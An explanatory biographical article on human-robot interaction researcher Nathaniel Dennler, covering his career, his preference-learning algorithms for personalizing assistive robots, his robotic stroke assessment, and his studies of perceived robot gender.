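# Nathaniel Dennler: career, research on personalized assistive robots, and work with Queer in AI

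## Who is Nathaniel Dennler, and what has his career been?

Nathaniel Dennler, who also publishes as Nathan Dennler and lists his pronouns as he/they, is a computer scientist who works on human-robot interaction. Most of his research is on assistive robots and how users can get the robots to behave the way they want. He earned a PhD at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2024, worked as a machine learning engineer at Uber for most of 2025, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral researcher in September 2025. He has also studied how people attribute gender to robots, and he is an organizer in Queer in AI, a volunteer-run international organization of queer people who work in or study artificial intelligence.

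### Assistive robots and why people personalize them

Human-robot interaction (HRI), also the name of the field's main conference, is the study of how people and robots communicate, work together and affect each other. An HRI researcher testing a robot arm that delivers a cup would want to know whether the person waiting found the motion alarming or annoyingly slow, and whether they would use the arm again, as well as whether it spilled the drink. Experiments therefore tend to involve human participants, and their answers to a questionnaire can matter as much as measurements of the robot's motion.

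A physically assistive robot helps by moving or handling things, such as handing someone a part during assembly, supporting a rehabilitation exercise or combing a person's hair. A socially assistive robot helps mainly through social interaction, such as coaching or encouragement. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists college students, children with learning differences, people with limited mobility and the elderly among the groups that socially assistive robots have served. A robot's embodiment is its physical form, including its shape, size, face and materials. People start forming expectations from the embodiment before the robot does anything.

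Personalization means changing a robot's behavior or appearance to suit a particular user. Dennler and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone an object. One person wants the object as quickly as possible and another prefers a cautious motion. Both preferences are right, so engineering alone can't determine which motion the robot should use. When the help is physical, the goal is often objective, but how the robot reaches it affects how efficiently the person and robot work together. People can also feel that a fully autonomous robot takes away their control over how it helps them. When the help is social, needs vary so much that developers cannot realistically build a system for each person.

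Earlier studies had found benefits from robots that adapt to their users, but in many of them researchers adjusted the robots by hand, using what they knew about each participant. That is hard to repeat in a home without a researcher. Dennler instead lets users adapt the robots themselves. This requires the robot to represent what the user wants, usually with a reward function, a formula that gives higher numbers to behaviors the user prefers. Much of Dennler's technical work is on preference learning, which estimates this function from a person's choices, rankings or other behavior.

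### Worcester, 2015–2019

Dennler graduated from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts in 2019 with a B.S. in computer science and a B.Eng. in robotics engineering. His CV, which runs to September 2025, lists two student projects from those years, including one on what self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, implies for student performance. Over the same period he worked in the institute's ASSISTments Lab, where he developed six randomized controlled trials for middle school mathematics students.

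In the other project, as a visiting researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the autumn of 2018, Dennler worked with two co-authors to develop a controller that used tactile feedback to plug in a USB device. He also reworked a camera-based touch sensor based on a design called GelSight. According to an older CV of his, the time to produce one sensor fell from three days to six hours.

He seems to have first encountered assistive robotics just before that, in the summer of 2018, as a visiting undergraduate in USC's Interaction Lab. He designed an on-screen robot face whose mouth moves in time with the text it speaks. After graduating, he spent the summer of 2019 at iRobot, the household robot maker, where he built a web-based animation tool that let users preview and customize the behavior of the company's products. He also won the interns' design competition with a prototype waste-disposal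 robot that gave a household live feedback on how much it threw away.

### Two labs at USC, 2019–2024

Dennler began his PhD in August 2019, earned a master's degree in computer science in 2022, and finished the PhD in 2024 with the dissertation *Physical and Social Adaptation for Assistive Robotic Interactions*. He had two advisers, each with a lab.

At Maja Matarić's Interaction Lab, which works on socially assistive robots, Dennler worked with occupational therapists to design games that pair stroke patients with robotic partners. Another project was a number-guessing game for people with cerebral palsy who were practicing with an orthosis, a brace worn on the body. He modeled how each player's engagement changed, so that the robot could choose feedback that kept them playing. At the lab, he also studied robots' embodiment and their perceived gender, the gender that observers attribute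 to them.

Dennler did the more algorithmic half of his research in Stefanos Nikolaidis's ICAROS Lab. There he modeled how people behave when they tell a robot what they prefer. He also wrote a controller that lets a robot arm follow a path without pressing too hard on the person, and built a hair-combing system for users with limited mobility. The user clicks once on an image of the hair, and the system plans the comb's path from that click.

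The split between the labs was loose in practice. Both advisers are co-authors on every robotics paper that Dennler led as a USC student.

He also helped write two successful grant applications. Amazon gave $100,000 for a 2022–2023 project on using augmented reality to learn what people want from robots in their homes. The larger grant, $1.2 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health, runs from 2024 to 2028 with Matarić as principal investigator. It funds personalized AI models meant to keep people engaged in cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety. Dennler drew on his undergraduate subject to frame the problem in terms of self-determination theory. He also formulated the mathematics for learning user preferences and designed the user studies.

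### Uber and MIT

Dennler spent the summers of 2022 and 2023 as an intern with Uber's consumer incentives group. In the first summer, he personalized promotions based on how people had used the platform. The personalized promotions did better on the company's key metrics than giving everyone the same one. Like personalizing a robot that combs hair, this work involved learning from someone's behavior what suits that person. He returned to Uber as a full-time machine learning engineer from January to September 2025.

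That month he became a postdoctoral researcher in the Collaborative Learning and Autonomy Research Lab (CLEAR Lab) at MIT, where he had given an invited talk in June. Andreea Bobu, an assistant professor in aeronautics and astronautics and in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), leads the group. Bobu says the group aims to build agents whose behavior stays consistent with human expectations, whether the human is an expert designer or a novice. Much of its work concerns what she calls shared task representations, which roughly means getting the robot and the person to treat the same aspects of a task as important. The lab tests its methods on personal robot arms and on assistants built from large language models.

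The move to MIT added language to the kinds of feedback Dennler works with, which at USC had mostly been users ranking or browsing robot behaviors. *Masked IRL* (2025), by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, including Dennler as third author, combined demonstrations of a task with spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from my laptop", and used a language model to work out which parts of the scene the robot could ignore. *GIFT* (2026), by Amin, Dennler and Bobu, is about carrying a person's intent over to new situations. A CLEAR Lab paper from October 2026, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, draws on *GIFT* for the step that broadens "avoid the laptop" to "avoid electronics".

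The newest document that places Dennler at MIT is from March 2026. *Improving through Interaction*, a preprint from that month, lists Dennler as corresponding author with an MIT address. It is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the manuscript carries a 2025 copyright line and an affiliation on a paper does not give a job title. Dennler's profile on the CSAIL website dates from 22 September 2025. A May 2026 copy of Dennler's personal website has a USC email address and doesn't mention MIT, but the page is probably out of date, since the CSAIL profile and the papers all place him at MIT.

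### Honors

There are fifteen honors on Dennler's CV, and the descriptions and percentages below are his own. Some say more about the work than others.

Dennler won the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate study, in April 2019. He had not yet begun his PhD, so the award was based on his promise, while his 2025 honors recognized work he had done by then. Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), a research conference, named him an RSS Pioneer, a distinction for early-career researchers. Dennler puts the selection at the top 15%. His dissertation was one of five finalists from all of USC's engineering disciplines for the William F. Ballhaus, Jr. Prize. USC also gave him its Order of the Laurel and the Palm, which recognizes leadership and service rather than research. He describes it as the university's highest honor of that kind, given to fewer than 1%.

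Two of Dennler's papers were finalists for best-paper awards at the 2025 HRI conference, which accepted about a quarter of submissions. He led *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, a finalist for best technical paper about learning people's preferences from what they do while exploring a robot's options. Uksang Yoo led *Soft and Compliant Contact-rich Hair Manipulation and Care*, a finalist for best systems paper on which Dennler was second of seven authors.

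Neither of the two finalist papers won. Dennler has won two paper awards, both for work that other people led. One was a best-poster award at HRI 2024 for an earlier stage of Yoo's hair-care robot, and the other was a 2023 best paper award for a 49-author study of Queer in AI. I think the finalist places are better evidence about his own research, since he was first author on one of those papers.

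### Papers and software

In robotics, as in most of computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last authors have usually supervised it. By that convention Dennler led a little over half of his output up to September 2025. Leaving out demonstrations, he was first author on 14 of 24 papers:

| Type of paper | Total | Dennler first author |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 4 | 3 |
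| Full conference papers | 13 | 7 |
| Short papers | 3 | 1 |
| Workshop papers | 4 | 3 |

The three journal articles he led reflect the range of his research. One, in *Science Robotics*, uses a robot arm to measure arm nonuse, the gap between what stroke survivors can do with the affected arm and what they do with it unprompted. Another examines the expectations people form from a robot's embodiment, and the third examines perceived gender. Most of the conference papers he led are about preference learning and rehabilitation. The others cover the hair-combing system and, in one paper, identifying harms that AI causes queer people.

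Dennler's publication page also lists joint work on a wider range of topics, including a study of synthetic voices for mindfulness meditation led by Zhonghao Shi and one of gender-ambiguous robot voices led by Ilaria Torre. Dennler was also sixth of nine authors on the paper for pyribs, a Python library for quality diversity optimization, which searches for many good solutions that differ from one another.

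Students did a fair amount of the work on the papers Dennler led. Three of the six authors on the embodiment article were undergraduates he supervised, as were two of the seven on the *Science Robotics* paper. Melina Daniilidis, a visiting summer student, later led a short paper on adjusting the difficulty of a cup-stacking exercise.

At MIT, he has mostly been a middle author so far. He is third of four on *Masked IRL*, second of three on *GIFT*, and third of four on QuickLAP, a method for teaching driving agents from language and physical corrections together. The exception is *Improving through Interaction*, which he led, but that paper continues his PhD work more than it starts a new line of research. Its algorithm was already among the software on his CV in September 2025, and both his USC advisers are co-authors alongside Bobu. This record is unsurprising, since he had been in the lab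 for half a year.

Dennler releases code or data for many of these projects, and he singles out two as tools for robotics researchers and hobbyists. One is PyLips, a Python package for building on-screen conversational characters. Using a screen instead of a mechanical face makes it much cheaper to try out a social robot. The idea goes back to the talking face he designed as a visiting undergraduate in 2018. In 2019, he supervised USC students on related projects in facial animation and speech for robot faces. He demonstrated the finished package in October 2024 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, with a co-author who had spent that summer at USC as a high school student.

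The other is the MUFaSAA dataset, which covers 165 socially interactive robots. For each one, it records design metaphors (the familiar things the robot's form calls to mind) and what people expect the robot to be able to do physically and socially. A designer can look up how people judged an existing body before building a similar one.

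## How does Dennler make assistive robots adapt to one person?

To adapt a robot to a person, Dennler gathers information about that person. In his stroke research, he measures how people move. In most of his other work, he has people compare robot behaviors.

### Measuring arm nonuse after a stroke

Some stroke survivors use their affected arm less than they could. This problem, called arm nonuse, is partly a learned habit, so practice can reduce it, but a therapist has to detect it first. In *New Robotic System Assesses Mobility After Stroke*, a 2023 news article from USC's Viterbi engineering school, Dennler said the aim was to assess "how much someone's performance in physical therapy transfers into real life."

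People may change which arm they use when they know they are being tested, so the standard clinical measure, the Actual Amount of Use Test (AAUT), starts in secret. An examiner covertly films the person doing 14 everyday tasks, such as pulling out a chair, then reveals the test and asks them to repeat the tasks using the affected arm as much as possible. The difference between the two rounds is the nonuse score. The test is no longer valid once a patient knows about the covert filming, so a therapist can't use it to track that patient's progress.

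Dennler, Cain and colleagues (2023), in *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals*, relied on time pressure instead. They took the idea from an earlier test in which people reached for lights on a flat surface, which they extended to three dimensions with a robot arm. The participant sits at a table with both index fingers on touch sensors. The robot arm moves a button to one of 100 locations, 10 to 30 cm from the sensors and up to 40 cm above the table. After a random delay of up to two seconds, the button lights up, and the participant has 3.1 seconds to press it. A second, socially assistive robot gives instructions and encouragement.

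Each participant goes through all 100 locations twice. In the spontaneous phase they use whichever hand will get there fastest, which leaves little time to think about which hand would look better. In the constrained phase they use only the affected arm. For every point x in the space, the constrained score c(x) is the probability that the person can reach the button in time with that arm. The spontaneous score s(x) combines how likely the person is to choose the affected arm there, how likely people without a stroke are to choose the arm on that side, and how the reaching times compare. The nonuse score adds up the differences:

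nonuse = Σ [c(x) − s(x)]

A high score means that the person can reach many places with the affected arm but seldom does. To cover the whole space, the researchers used Gaussian processes, which predict values at untested points from nearby tested points.

The analysis covers 14 stroke survivors, 12 of whom completed all three sessions, held at least four days apart. Ten adults without a stroke provided the baseline. Scores agreed closely across sessions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is for the average of three sessions. The standard conversion gives about 0.77 for a single session, which is more relevant to a clinic that tests each patient once. Scores from the first and second sessions correlated at 0.662, compared with 0.948 for the second and third, so Dennler and colleagues recommend a short practice session.

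Agreement with the AAUT was weaker, at 0.693, and only 13 people had scores on both, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. A perfect match would have been surprising because the robot tests only reaching, while the AAUT includes finger work such as taking business cards out of a box. The AAUT is also dated, since one of its tasks is putting a Polaroid in a photo album.

The robot's test also maps where a person uses each hand, which the AAUT does not. One participant with an affected right side used the right hand for 37% of the space, compared with 60% in the baseline group. This person still tended to use it for low targets on the right and avoided it mainly for high ones. A therapist could use such a map to choose exercises.

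The test is standardized, so it is the same for everyone, but participants asked for changes to suit them, including farther targets, music, and stickers in USC colors for the robot.

### Combing hair

Dennler's hair-combing robot uses a neural network to find the hair in a camera image, then calculates which way the hair runs at each pixel. It plans a path for the comb that starts at the user's click and follows the hair's direction in small steps. The user sees a preview and can reject it. In *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System*, Dennler, Shin and colleagues (2021) asked 48 people online whether such paths could brush the hair, on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's paths averaged 1.53, compared with 0.99 for paths that took the shortest way down and 1.70 for paths drawn by a person. The raters saw lines on computer-generated hairstyles, so the scores measure the planning, not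 how the combing feels.

### Learning a reward function from rankings

A click is enough for combing because the direction of the hair determines most of the comb's path. Other preferences are harder to specify. Someone who dislikes how a robot hands over a cup may not know whether the problem was the speed, the height or the angle, but they can usually say which of three handovers they liked best. Dennler's main method learns from rankings of this kind.

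The method describes each trajectory ξ, meaning the sequence of states and actions that makes up one behavior, by a short list of features Φ(ξ), such as its speed and its distance from the user. Each user has a list of weights ω, one for each feature. The reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights:

R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ)

Suppose a user has a weight of −1 for speed and 0.5 for distance. A fast, close handover with a speed of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2 gets a reward of −0.7. A slower, more distant handover with a speed of 0.2 and a distance of 0.6 gets 0.1. Personalizing the robot then means estimating ω.

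People are not perfectly consistent, so the method treats their choices as probabilities. When a user picks the best of several options, the chance of picking option ξi is

P(ξi) = exp R(ξi) / Σ exp R(ξj)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. If two handovers have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the user picks the better one 52% of the time and the worse one 48%. If the rewards are 1 and −1, the split is 88 to 12. For a ranking, the method applies the rule repeatedly: the user picks the best option, then the best of those left. Three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 come out in the right order only 19% of the time, barely better than the 17% from shuffling them. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the figure is 49%. Similar options therefore produce noisy rankings, and the robot learns little from them.

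After each ranking, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of ω, raising the probability of values that made the ranking likely and lowering the rest.

### Choosing which behaviors to show

The robot also has to choose which behaviors to show next. Dennler, Shi and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this, CMA-ES-IG, in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024). The algorithm combines two existing approaches.

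One way to choose which options to show the user is to maximize information gain, which means showing the options whose ranking should teach the robot the most. The robot can't yet rank these options because its current estimate gives them equal rewards. They should also be different enough for the user to tell them apart.

With this approach, the robot's best suggestion gets worse as the robot learns what the user wants. If the features are scaled so that every behavior lies in a ball of radius 1, and ω has length 1, the user's ideal behavior points in the same direction as ω and has a reward of 1. Options with equal estimated rewards lie on a flat slice through the ball, at right angles to the estimate. The widest slice, where options can be farthest apart, passes through the center, and every option on it has an estimated reward of zero. If the estimate is 60 degrees from ω, an option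 on that slice can have a true reward as high as sin 60°, or 0.87. At 10 degrees, the maximum is 0.17. The user sees only the suggestions, and so has no sign that the robot is learning.

The other approach, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), is a general-purpose optimization method. It samples options from a normal distribution over the features. After each ranking, it moves the center of the distribution toward the options the user ranked highest and stretches the distribution in directions that look promising. The suggestions improve over time, but the samples cluster around the center, so the user often has to rank behaviors that look almost the same. By the choice rule above, such a ranking is mostly noise and can move the distribution the wrong way.

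CMA-ES-IG draws many candidates from the cloud instead of a handful. K-means clustering then sorts them into as many groups as there are options to show, and the user ranks the centers of the groups. The options improve because the cloud moves toward what the user likes, and they stay distinguishable because each comes from a different part of it. The K-means step is from the 2026 preprint; the 2024 version picked a representative candidate from each group, which has much the same effect. Clustering is a faster substitute for calculating information gain directly. In the preprint, Dennler and colleagues report that with 32 features, choosing a set of options took about 5 milliseconds, against more than 6 seconds for information gain.

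### Simulated users

Dennler and colleagues first compared the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. Alignment is how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the true weights, with 1 as a perfect match. Quality is the average true reward of the options shown. Both measures are averaged over the whole session.

| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Quality, 8 features | Quality, 32 features |
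|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | 0.374 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.488 | 0.688 | 0.450 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.527 |

The information-gain options had a quality of almost exactly zero, as expected from the geometry. CMA-ES-IG showed the best options in every case, but it learned the user's weights most accurately only when there were many features. With four or eight features, information gain was significantly more accurate in the 2026 simulations.

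The preprint adds four simulated tasks (landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice), each with four features. CMA-ES-IG again showed better options in all of them. Dennler and colleagues say its accuracy was within 0.03 of the other methods on every task. This seems inconsistent with their figures for the voice task, where alignment was 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

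### Teaching real robots

Both papers describe the same user study, with 14 participants aged 19 to 32. Each participant taught a JACO2 arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to gesture happiness, sadness and anger. They used a different algorithm for each object and each emotion, without knowing its name. They ranked three behaviors at a time. Pilot participants had asked for a way to go back to behaviors they had liked, so the screen included a box for the current favorite.

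After each algorithm, participants rated from 0 to 8 how easy the teaching was and how much the robot had adapted to them. After each robot, they ranked the three algorithms, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Method | Ease of use | Adaptation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

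The ratings differ by well under a point, and the difference in ease of use between CMA-ES-IG and information gain was not statistically significant. The ranking is much clearer. Participants preferred CMA-ES-IG to both alternatives, and this preference was statistically significant despite the small sample.

The study is decent evidence that people would rather teach a robot with CMA-ES-IG, but much weaker evidence that the robot ends up behaving better, which it did not measure directly. The handovers had four features and the gestures six, and in simulation information gain was the more accurate learning method at about those numbers of features.

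Dennler and colleagues note that the participants were university students, while people with motor impairments have the most to gain and might have to give their rankings by eye tracker or voice. They also note that the robot needs a ready-made collection of behaviors that all do the job. They had 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures to draw on, and such collections take a lot of work to build. Participants spent only five minutes with each algorithm, so the study can't show whether they would still like what they had chosen after a week of use.

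The linear reward looks like a more serious restriction. With a single weight on speed, faster is always better or always worse, so the reward can't represent a preference for medium speed. Dennler and colleagues accept this because the features can be as complicated as necessary. If one feature measures closeness to medium speed, a linear reward can represent this preference. This is a reasonable defense, but it means the method can only be as good as its features.

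### Learning features from what people explore

In the user study, the features came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each trajectory into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. These features capture how movements differ physically, which may have little to do with what people care about. Researchers can get more meaningful features by asking users to label behaviors, but labeling is tedious and delays the customizing they came to do.

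Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, found that people produce usable labels as they customize a robot. They had 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. Participants chose a video, a sound and a head movement for each of four messages, such as "searching" or "I have the item". They could browse up to 100 options at a time from a database of several thousand, and have the robot try out any that looked interesting.

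The method, CLEA, splits the options on each screen into those that the user tried and those that the user ignored. It then takes two behaviors from one set, A and P, and one from the other, N, and trains a neural network to reduce

max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

Here d is the squared distance between two behaviors' features, and α is a margin. The value falls to zero once N's squared distance from A exceeds P's by at least α. Over many such triplets, behaviors that the same people tend to try end up with similar features.

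The labels are crude, since a user may have ignored an option only because they never scrolled down to it, and two ignored options may have nothing in common. But when Dennler and colleagues tested the features on 42 other people, they found that the features held more of the information relevant to people's preferences than features learned from the robot's behaviors alone. They also needed fewer interactions and fewer dimensions, and seemed better suited to explaining the robot's behavior. Because the test used new people, it suggests that one group's browsing can reduce the work for the next group. CLEA would fit naturally with CMA-ES-IG, with CLEA supplying the features and CMA-ES-IG choosing what to show, but the CMA-ES-IG user study did not test that combination.

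### Adding language at MIT

Masked IRL, the MIT method, uses a language model to find which parts of a scene the robot can ignore. During training, it penalizes the reward function if changing those parts changes the reward. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to work out what they were avoiding. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. The robot gets the positions of objects as a list of numbers, but the researchers plan to add cameras, according to MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department.

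In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined spoken remarks with physical corrections, such as a nudge of a car's steering wheel. The reward estimate depends more on the correction when the remark is vague. Combining the two cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using corrections alone.

Dennler is second of four authors on *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which presents FLEX, a method that adds, broadens or removes a feature based on a user's remarks. The 12 study participants rated FLEX above two alternatives at understanding what they meant. However, FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, so it works well for preferences that most people share but fails for personal or unusual ones.

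## What makes people see a robot as having a gender?

A robot's voice and clothes, both of which can be personalized, affect whether people see it as masculine or feminine. People may then apply stereotypes about men and women to the robot. As Dennler, Kian and colleagues note in *Designing Robot Identity* (2024), participants in one experiment accepted a masculine robot more readily for security work and a feminine one more readily for healthcare. A UNESCO report criticized companies for making feminine voice assistants that are eager to please and tolerate abuse, and Dennler and colleagues argue that such assistants can worsen how people treat women.

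Of the 13 experiments that Dennler and colleagues list, six found that a robot's gender changed how people judged or treated it, and seven found little or no effect. One possible reason for the mixed results is that several researchers tried to make a robot masculine or feminine without checking whether people saw it that way. Dennler's own studies test whether people see a robot's gender as the designers intended.

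### What people expect from a robot's body

A design metaphor can shape what people expect from a robot, just as the image of a desk with folders shapes what they expect from a computer desktop. In *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2023) built the MUFaSAA dataset of 165 robots. They made a picture showing each robot from the front and side, with a human figure or hand for scale, and then ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

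In the first study, 382 participants named the people, animals, characters or objects that each robot looked like. Their answers included a vacuum cleaner, a penguin and WALL-E. The researchers used the most common answers to classify 91 robots as mechanical, 46 as human-like and 28 as animal-like. Another 803 people rated social impressions such as warmth and femininity, and 805 rated what the robots could probably do. Each person rated at most five robots, and each robot received about 19 usable ratings per study.

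People expected the most from human-like robots. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the ability to perceive and understand the surroundings at 0.95 for human-like robots, 0.26 for mechanical ones and −0.14 for animal-like ones. Robots that reminded people of a baby averaged −0.45, compared with 1.23 for those that reminded them of "a person". If a robot looked good at moving around and handling things, people also tended to think it could see and understand more, although wheels and arms don't improve a robot's vision. Adding an arm may therefore disappoint users by leading them to expect the robot to see and understand more than it can.

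Participants rated femininity and masculinity separately, so a robot could score high on both or neither. They clearly associated about a third of the human-like robots with either femininity or masculinity, compared with 13% of the mechanical robots and none of the animal-like ones. No robot scored clearly high on both.

Dennler and colleagues used the robots' physical features to predict the ratings, and kept the features that predicted better than randomly shuffled copies of themselves. People tended to see a robot as more feminine if it was short, lightweight, curved or beige, or had blush on its cheeks or a waist much narrower than its hips. (The paper's summary of results lists a "high" waist-to-hip ratio, but the researchers had coded a low one, meaning a waist less than 0.8 times as wide as the hips.) Taller, heavier robots with visible joints and fewer curves seemed more masculine.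 Blush raised femininity ratings without lowering masculinity ratings, which suggests that the two are not simply opposites.

These features go together in existing robots. Short robots are usually light as well, so a designer can't use the ratings to predict the effect of changing only the height.

### Changing the voice

*Designing Robot Identity* offers better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers changed the cues themselves. In its first study, 65 people listened to six synthetic adult voices from Amazon's Polly service. The researchers shifted the pitch of each voice at random by up to three semitones. Listeners' ratings of masculinity and femininity were almost exact opposites, so Dennler and colleagues merged them into one scale from −3 (masculine) to 3 (feminine). A zero could mean that a voice sounded both masculine and feminine, or neither.

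Perceived gender changed significantly with pitch for only one voice, Kendra:

| Kendra's average pitch | Rating |
|---|---|
| 116–128 Hz | −0.97 |
| 128–143 Hz | 0.75 |
| 143–164 Hz | 2.27 |

The researchers chose these three bands after looking at the data, which makes the differences seem more certain than they are. Still, a gap of more than three points is unlikely to be due to chance. Listeners also found Kendra about equally clear and realistic in all three bands, so a designer could change its perceived gender without making it harder to understand.

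The gender listeners heard in a voice depended on more than its pitch. At 125 Hz, they heard the voices Kendra, Joey and Matthew as masculine, Joanna and Kimberly as ambiguous, and Salli as feminine, so there is probably no single pitch that makes every voice sound neutral.

### Dressing the robot

In the second study, 93 people rated pictures of Quori, a humanoid robot designed to look gender-neutral. Dennler sewed masculine and feminine outfits for two jobs, with a vest for a hotel receptionist and a lab coat for a medical professional. The masculine outfits had a tie, pointed collars and lapels, and padding in the shoulders and arms, an idea that came from drag queens. The feminine outfits had a soft bow, rounded collars and narrower shoulders. Both versions used the same fabrics, and participants saw no significant difference in cost or quality.

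| Outfit | Receptionist: femininity | Receptionist: masculinity | Medical: femininity | Medical: masculinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 0.93 | −0.89 | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| None | 0.74 | −1.33 | 0.86 | −1.79 |
| Masculine | −0.78 | 0.70 | −0.81 | 0.64 |

The masculine outfits made Quori seem more masculine, as intended. The feminine outfits made no significant difference compared with no clothes, because people already saw the undressed robot as feminine. When participants compared all three receptionist versions, 51 of the 93 picked the undressed one as the most feminine. Some said it looked slimmer. Other researchers have used supposedly androgynous robots without first testing how people saw them, and this result suggests that they should have tested them.

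The researchers changed Quori's face along with its clothes. The feminine version had larger eyes, thinner eyebrows and redder lips, for example. Because the ratings are for the whole look, the clothes may account for only part of the effect.

### Combining voice, clothes and job

In the third study, the researchers combined the three looks with three versions of the Kendra voice, raised one semitone to sound feminine, lowered one to sound ambiguous and lowered three to sound masculine. Each of 273 people watched two 90-second videos of Quori. In one, it took a patient's pulse and had the patient make faces as a nerve test. In the other, it changed a hotel booking on a guest's instructions.

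Voice had by far the largest effect. After allowing for the other cues, it explained 35% of the variation in femininity ratings for the receptionist and 25% for the medical robot. Appearance had a significant effect of its own on only one of the four sets of ratings, the medical robot's femininity, where it explained about 4%. The outfits that had influenced the robot's perceived gender in pictures made little difference once it spoke.

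Dennler and colleagues also argue that the effects of gender cues don't simply add together. Their direct test of this is weak, because the effect of appearance depended on the voice in only one of four comparisons, and that result would not be statistically significant after the standard correction for running four tests.

The ratings of the robot with the ambiguous voice are better evidence. In the hotel video, people rated this robot as less masculine when it was dressed than when it was undressed. The picture ratings would predict the opposite, since the undressed Quori had a masculinity rating of −1.33 and the two receptionist outfits averaged about −0.10. In the medical video, clothes made the robot seem more masculine, as the pictures would predict. (The paper plots the ratings for the combinations without listing them.)

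Dennler and colleagues attribute this to the outfits reminding people of the job, since people think of receptionists as feminine and medical professionals as masculine. The support for this comes from the hotel result, because the clothes alone would have had the opposite effect. But the effect is small and accounts for about 5% of the variation in masculinity ratings.

Neither voice nor appearance significantly changed how warm, competent or discomforting the robot seemed, and a robot with a masculine voice and feminine clothes, or the reverse, was rated no worse than one whose voice and clothes matched. The robot's job did affect these ratings. People rated the medical robot as less warm, less competent and more discomforting, perhaps because they prefer a robot that takes instructions to one that gives them. So people seem to have used the job to decide the robot's gender, but there is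 no sign that its gender affected their ratings, though ninety seconds of video may be too short to show such an effect.

### An ambiguous voice

Designers often can't change a robot's body or job, but they can easily change its voice. In *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?* (2023), Torre, Lagerstedt, Dennler and colleagues showed 111 people online videos of a robot whose body and occupation either matched or clashed with gender stereotypes. They found evidence that an ambiguous voice can make people gender a robot less, even when it has stereotypically masculine or feminine attributes.

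This does not fully answer the question in the title. People may stereotype a robot less if they don't see it as masculine or feminine, but a drop in gendering doesn't show that they stereotype it less. The hotel and medical videos are a reason for caution, because people seem to have used the robot's job as a gender cue when its voice was ambiguous. Both results could be right, since an ambiguous voice may weaken gendering overall while the job still influences whether people see the robot as masculine or feminine.

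Torre also worked with De Cet, Sturdee and colleagues on a later study, *Sketching Robots*, which used sketching to explore how people imagine robots with different voices. They are more optimistic, and think ambiguous voices could reduce gender bias even for robots that work as security guards or secretaries.

### Who gave the ratings, and how

The voice, clothing and video studies had 431 participants in total, all in the United States. About 79% were white and 52 people identified as LGBTQ+, but only five were non-binary, which is few for research that draws on queer theory and aims to include non-binary perspectives. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that their participants skewed toward white men, and suggest repeating the studies with other groups, especially queer people. They defend working online because it reached a wider range of people, but accept that people may gender a robot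 differently when they meet it in person. The design metaphors study has the same limitation, and recommends treating its ratings as expectations that people have before they interact with a robot.

Asking whether a robot "seems feminine" may also have affected the answers, because it makes people think about gender when they otherwise might not. A less direct method is to ask people for a name. In a pilot for *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), listeners named two voices that the researchers had altered to sound ambiguous. Even the more ambiguous voice got a clearly masculine or feminine name a third of the time. Participants in Dennler's video study also named the robot, but the paper's conclusions about gender are based on the direct ratings.

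### Should designers avoid gender cues?

The best argument for leaving out gender cues is that people can't apply gender stereotypes to a robot they don't see as gendered. The animal-like robots in MUFaSAA show that such robots are possible. Designers might not lose much by leaving the cues out, since they didn't make robots seem warmer or more competent in the video study. But people are hard to keep from gendering a robot that talks or looks human. Listeners gendered all six Polly voices, and Quori seemed feminine despite its designers' efforts. Animal-like robots avoid the problem, but people expect less of them.

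Ambiguous cues are a more practical option for these robots because they can make a robot seem less gendered without giving it a new body or a different job. Some companies and designers have already tried this with voice assistants. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) mention a pilot project called Q and an optional voice for Apple's Siri. Dennler and colleagues warn that "androgyny is not a panacea", since people may fall back on stereotypes about the robot's job. They also doubt that any design could be androgynous everywhere, because ideas about gender differ between cultures.

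Designers could also keep the gender cues and try to weaken their effect. In a Penn State study that Yu describes in *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices*, a robot with a round face and big eyes recommended avocado toast. Men and women responded similarly whether this "cute" robot had a male or female design.

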